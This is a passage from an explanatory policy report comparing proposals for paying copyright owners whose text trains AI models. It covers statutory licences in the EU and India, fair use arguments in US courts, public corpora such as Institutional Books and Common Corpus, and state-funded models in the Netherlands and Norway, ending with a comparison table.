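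A 2019 directive still governs commercial AI training in the EU and lets owners opt out. Two studies commissioned by the European Parliament in 2025 recommended paying them, as DPIIT recounts. One proposed a new exception for AI training, with a right to payment that creators could not sign away. Collecting societies would handle the payments, and creators could still opt out in machine-readable form. The other study advised legislators to drop opt-outs and make statutory licensing the default, with the royalty set at the lowest level that keeps creators producing new work.

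The United Kingdom's exception covers only non-commercial research. A university could rely on it while training a model, but might struggle to call the work non-commercial if it released the weights for companies to use. The exception also forbids passing the copies on, so the university could not publish the corpus. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on copyright and AI but left the exception unchanged.

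The U.S. Copyright Office opposed a compulsory licence, partly because regulated rates are hard to undo. The Office would first consider extended collective licensing if the voluntary market failed. Under that system, a body that represents many owners can also license the work of non-members unless they opt out. The Indian committee feared that such a body would hold out for high fees, which would hurt startups most.

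### Paying owners when nobody can trace their work

Sag objects that nobody can trace which works shaped a model's answer. This problem applies to statutory licences too, and Sag expects a collecting body to work more like a tax. DPIIT says the internet may have a billion copyright owners. If a scheme collected $1 billion a year and split it equally among them, each would get $1 before costs, which is about the smallest direct deposit that ASCAP considers worth making.

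The Indian committee accepts that tracing does not work, and cites a submission that Sag co-wrote. Its scheme avoids the problem for developers by charging them a flat percentage. An organisation for each class of work would then share the money among owners who had registered their works. Registration would cut the number of claimants but favour owners who had heard of the scheme. The committee rejected the EU's opt-out partly because small creators would not know to use it, and the same creators may not know to register.

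In *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to knowledge, welcomes India's proposed move from permission to train towards payment when a company earns money from a model. It criticises the plan for paying only rights holders, because it sees AI's damage to the wider information ecosystem as a problem beyond copyright. If the royalty works like a tax, a government could spend part of it on public archives, which would directly help open developers.

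Sag's objection is weaker where a few organisations own the text and everyone knows it is in the corpus, because a buyer can then pay for the supply of text without measuring its influence. Peukert's idea of setting rates by type of data also avoids tracing individual works, though someone would still have to divide the money within each type.

### A penalty for exclusive deals

García would leave most contracts alone but limit exclusive deals to a set period, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could license the same content on terms set by law, and the owner could not refuse. García would set the statutory rate somewhat below what a well-functioning market would produce. Economists call this a penalty default, a fallback unattractive enough that people bargain to avoid it. Owners could avoid the rate by not selling exclusively.

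If this had been law in May 2024, OpenAI's contract with News Corp, if it really was exclusive, would have opened to everyone that November. Meta's purchase of the same content became public only in March 2026. But most known deals are non-exclusive, so a publisher could sell to OpenAI and Meta, refuse everyone else, and never trigger the licence. The licence would not have applied to Westlaw either, because Westlaw kept its headnotes for its own products and signed no exclusive deal.

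The statutory terms, which García has not drafted, would determine whether the university team could publish weights trained on this text. If each archive charged a fixed fee, the team could not afford most archives, even at a reduced rate.

### Asking courts to look past the deals

The proposal that is easiest to adopt needs no new law. Lemley and Noti-Victor worry that large companies' licensing contracts weaken smaller rivals' legal defence, so they want judges to give those contracts little weight when deciding whether training is fair use. They argue that if a use is highly transformative, one company's willingness to pay should not oblige everyone else to pay.

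They would also have judges check whether settlements harm competitors. Judges already review class action settlements for fairness to absent class members and antitrust decrees for the public interest. In a copyright case, a judge who saw a risk could invite comments from other AI companies before approving the deal. Plaintiffs in other cases now cite Anthropic's settlement, which shows how such a deal can affect companies that had no part in it.

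A broad fair use ruling would help the university team because the team would owe no fee, however many people downloaded its model. The ruling would not give the team access to paywalled archives or settle whether it could publish its corpus. Copyright owners would also receive no payment, so if Peukert is right that unpaid writers withdraw their work, the free web would keep shrinking. Judges have differed on whether lost training fees count against fair use, and no appeals court has decided the question in a chatbot case.

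### Text that anyone can republish

Public corpora are the only option that lets a developer publish all of its training data. Their text is out of copyright or openly licensed, so nobody has to pay for permission, though someone has to pay for scanning and cleaning.

Harvard's Institutional Books, released in 2025, contains about 983,000 volumes and 242 billion tokens, more than three times the text in the archives of 50 large newspapers. The scans came from Google's book project. Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work, so companies with closed models helped provide text that their competitors can use. Fewer than half of the books are in English. Many date from the nineteenth century, so the collection can add history and literature but not current medicine or news.

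Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is much larger, at about 2 trillion tokens. That is about 13% the size of Llama 3's corpus and less than 6% of the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 8B. It mixes public-domain works with openly licensed text and code. Lemley and Noti-Victor mention it as an alternative to copyrighted text but say it does not work well across all domains. Developers can combine it with the Common Pile, but the two draw on some of the same kinds of sources, so the combined corpus would be smaller than the sum of their sizes.

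Authors Alliance is working on a Public Interest Corpus built from books in library collections. The corpus could fill the gap between old public-domain books and the modern ones that closed developers buy and scan. To include books still in copyright, a library would need permission or a successful fair use defence, and it might still have to restrict who could download them.

### Models that the state pays for

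A government can also buy the right to train on data and give away the resulting model. The Netherlands and Norway are both trying this, on different terms.

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is building a language model called GPT-NL from scratch with SURF, the universities' computing cooperative, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The Dutch government has allocated €13.5 million, roughly a third of what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp each year. According to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, the organisations that supply data sit on a Content Board that has a say in the model's future, and part of the model's revenue goes back to creators. Dutch news publishers are among the suppliers.

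GPT-NL's developers will publish their source code and detailed information about the dataset, but will release the weights only under a controlled licence. TNO wants to know who is using the model so that it can tell them about updates, for example after an owner withdraws data. The licence deals with the tracking problem that Meta raised with the Copyright Office, at least for users who follow the terms, and makes revenue sharing possible. It also makes GPT-NL less open than Apertus or Olmo 3, whose weights anyone can download without such control.

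Norway paid for the right to release its language models more freely. Some rights holders had disputed whether their agreements allowed the National Library to publish its earlier models. To settle the question of release in advance, the government reached a new agreement in December 2025 with Kopinor, a licensing body acting for the newspaper publishers' association. According to Kopinor's *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), the agreement is meant to let the library train Norwegian models on protected text and share them with the public, while compensating the owners.

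The National Library of Norway may train only on newspaper articles that are at least a year old, and it says this cutoff moves forward with each new model. Publishers can therefore still sell access to current news, and anyone who runs one of the models needs another source for recent events.

The library launched the first models on 10 August 2026, in both written forms of Norwegian. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that the developers had used newspaper text in pretraining and later training, and that public bodies and companies could use the models for free. The publishers' association, Mediebedriftene, welcomed the models in *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026), crediting Norway with taking the lead in making models trained on licensed text freely available.

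The library adapted the licence for the weights from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, but added limits on how people may use the models, which the usual definition of open source does not allow. The library keeps the newspaper corpus, so a Norwegian startup can build on the finished models but does not get the articles to train its own.

The benefit of newspapers to model quality is uncertain. In the National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the acting national librarian, Trond Myklebust, predicted that access to newspapers would make the models perform far better. The library's earlier experiment supports this mainly for models trained from scratch. The library's *NB-License* (2026) includes wording for models whose training starts from another developer's weights, and newspapers may add little to those.

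Norway had advantages that a larger country would lack. One body could negotiate for the newspapers, the library already held most of the text, and few commercial developers were competing to buy it. An American version would involve many more publishers, some of which already earn tens of millions of dollars a year from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. They could license their archives for training a public model without handing them to competitors, but they would worry that a free model would reduce what those companies would pay. The developer would also have to prevent the model from memorising articles.

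| Proposal | Who pays | Who gains access | Can the developer publish weights? | Can it publish the corpus? | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert's statutory licence | Developers, with large firms paying most | Any qualified developer | Not specified | Not specified | How to set the rate |
| India's mandatory licence | Developers, from revenue | Anyone with lawful access | Yes, and it owes nothing if the model earns nothing | No | The rate, and who owes it when others sell services built on the weights |
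| García's access licence | Developers, at a regulated rate | Any developer, about six months after an exclusive deal | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Whether many deals would trigger it |
| Courts discount existing deals | Nobody | US developers, for text they can already get | Yes, if training is fair use | Not settled | Whether appeals courts will agree in a chatbot case |
| Public corpora | Donors, companies and public institutions | Everyone | Yes | Yes, where the text is free to share | Whether there is enough text for the largest models |
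| GPT-NL | The Dutch state, with later revenue shared | Users who accept a controlled licence | Only under that licence | Detailed information, not the licensed text | The finished model and the revenue share |
| Norway's newspaper agreement | The Norwegian state | Everyone can use the models, but only the library trains on the text | Yes, with limits on use | No | How much newspapers improve the released models |
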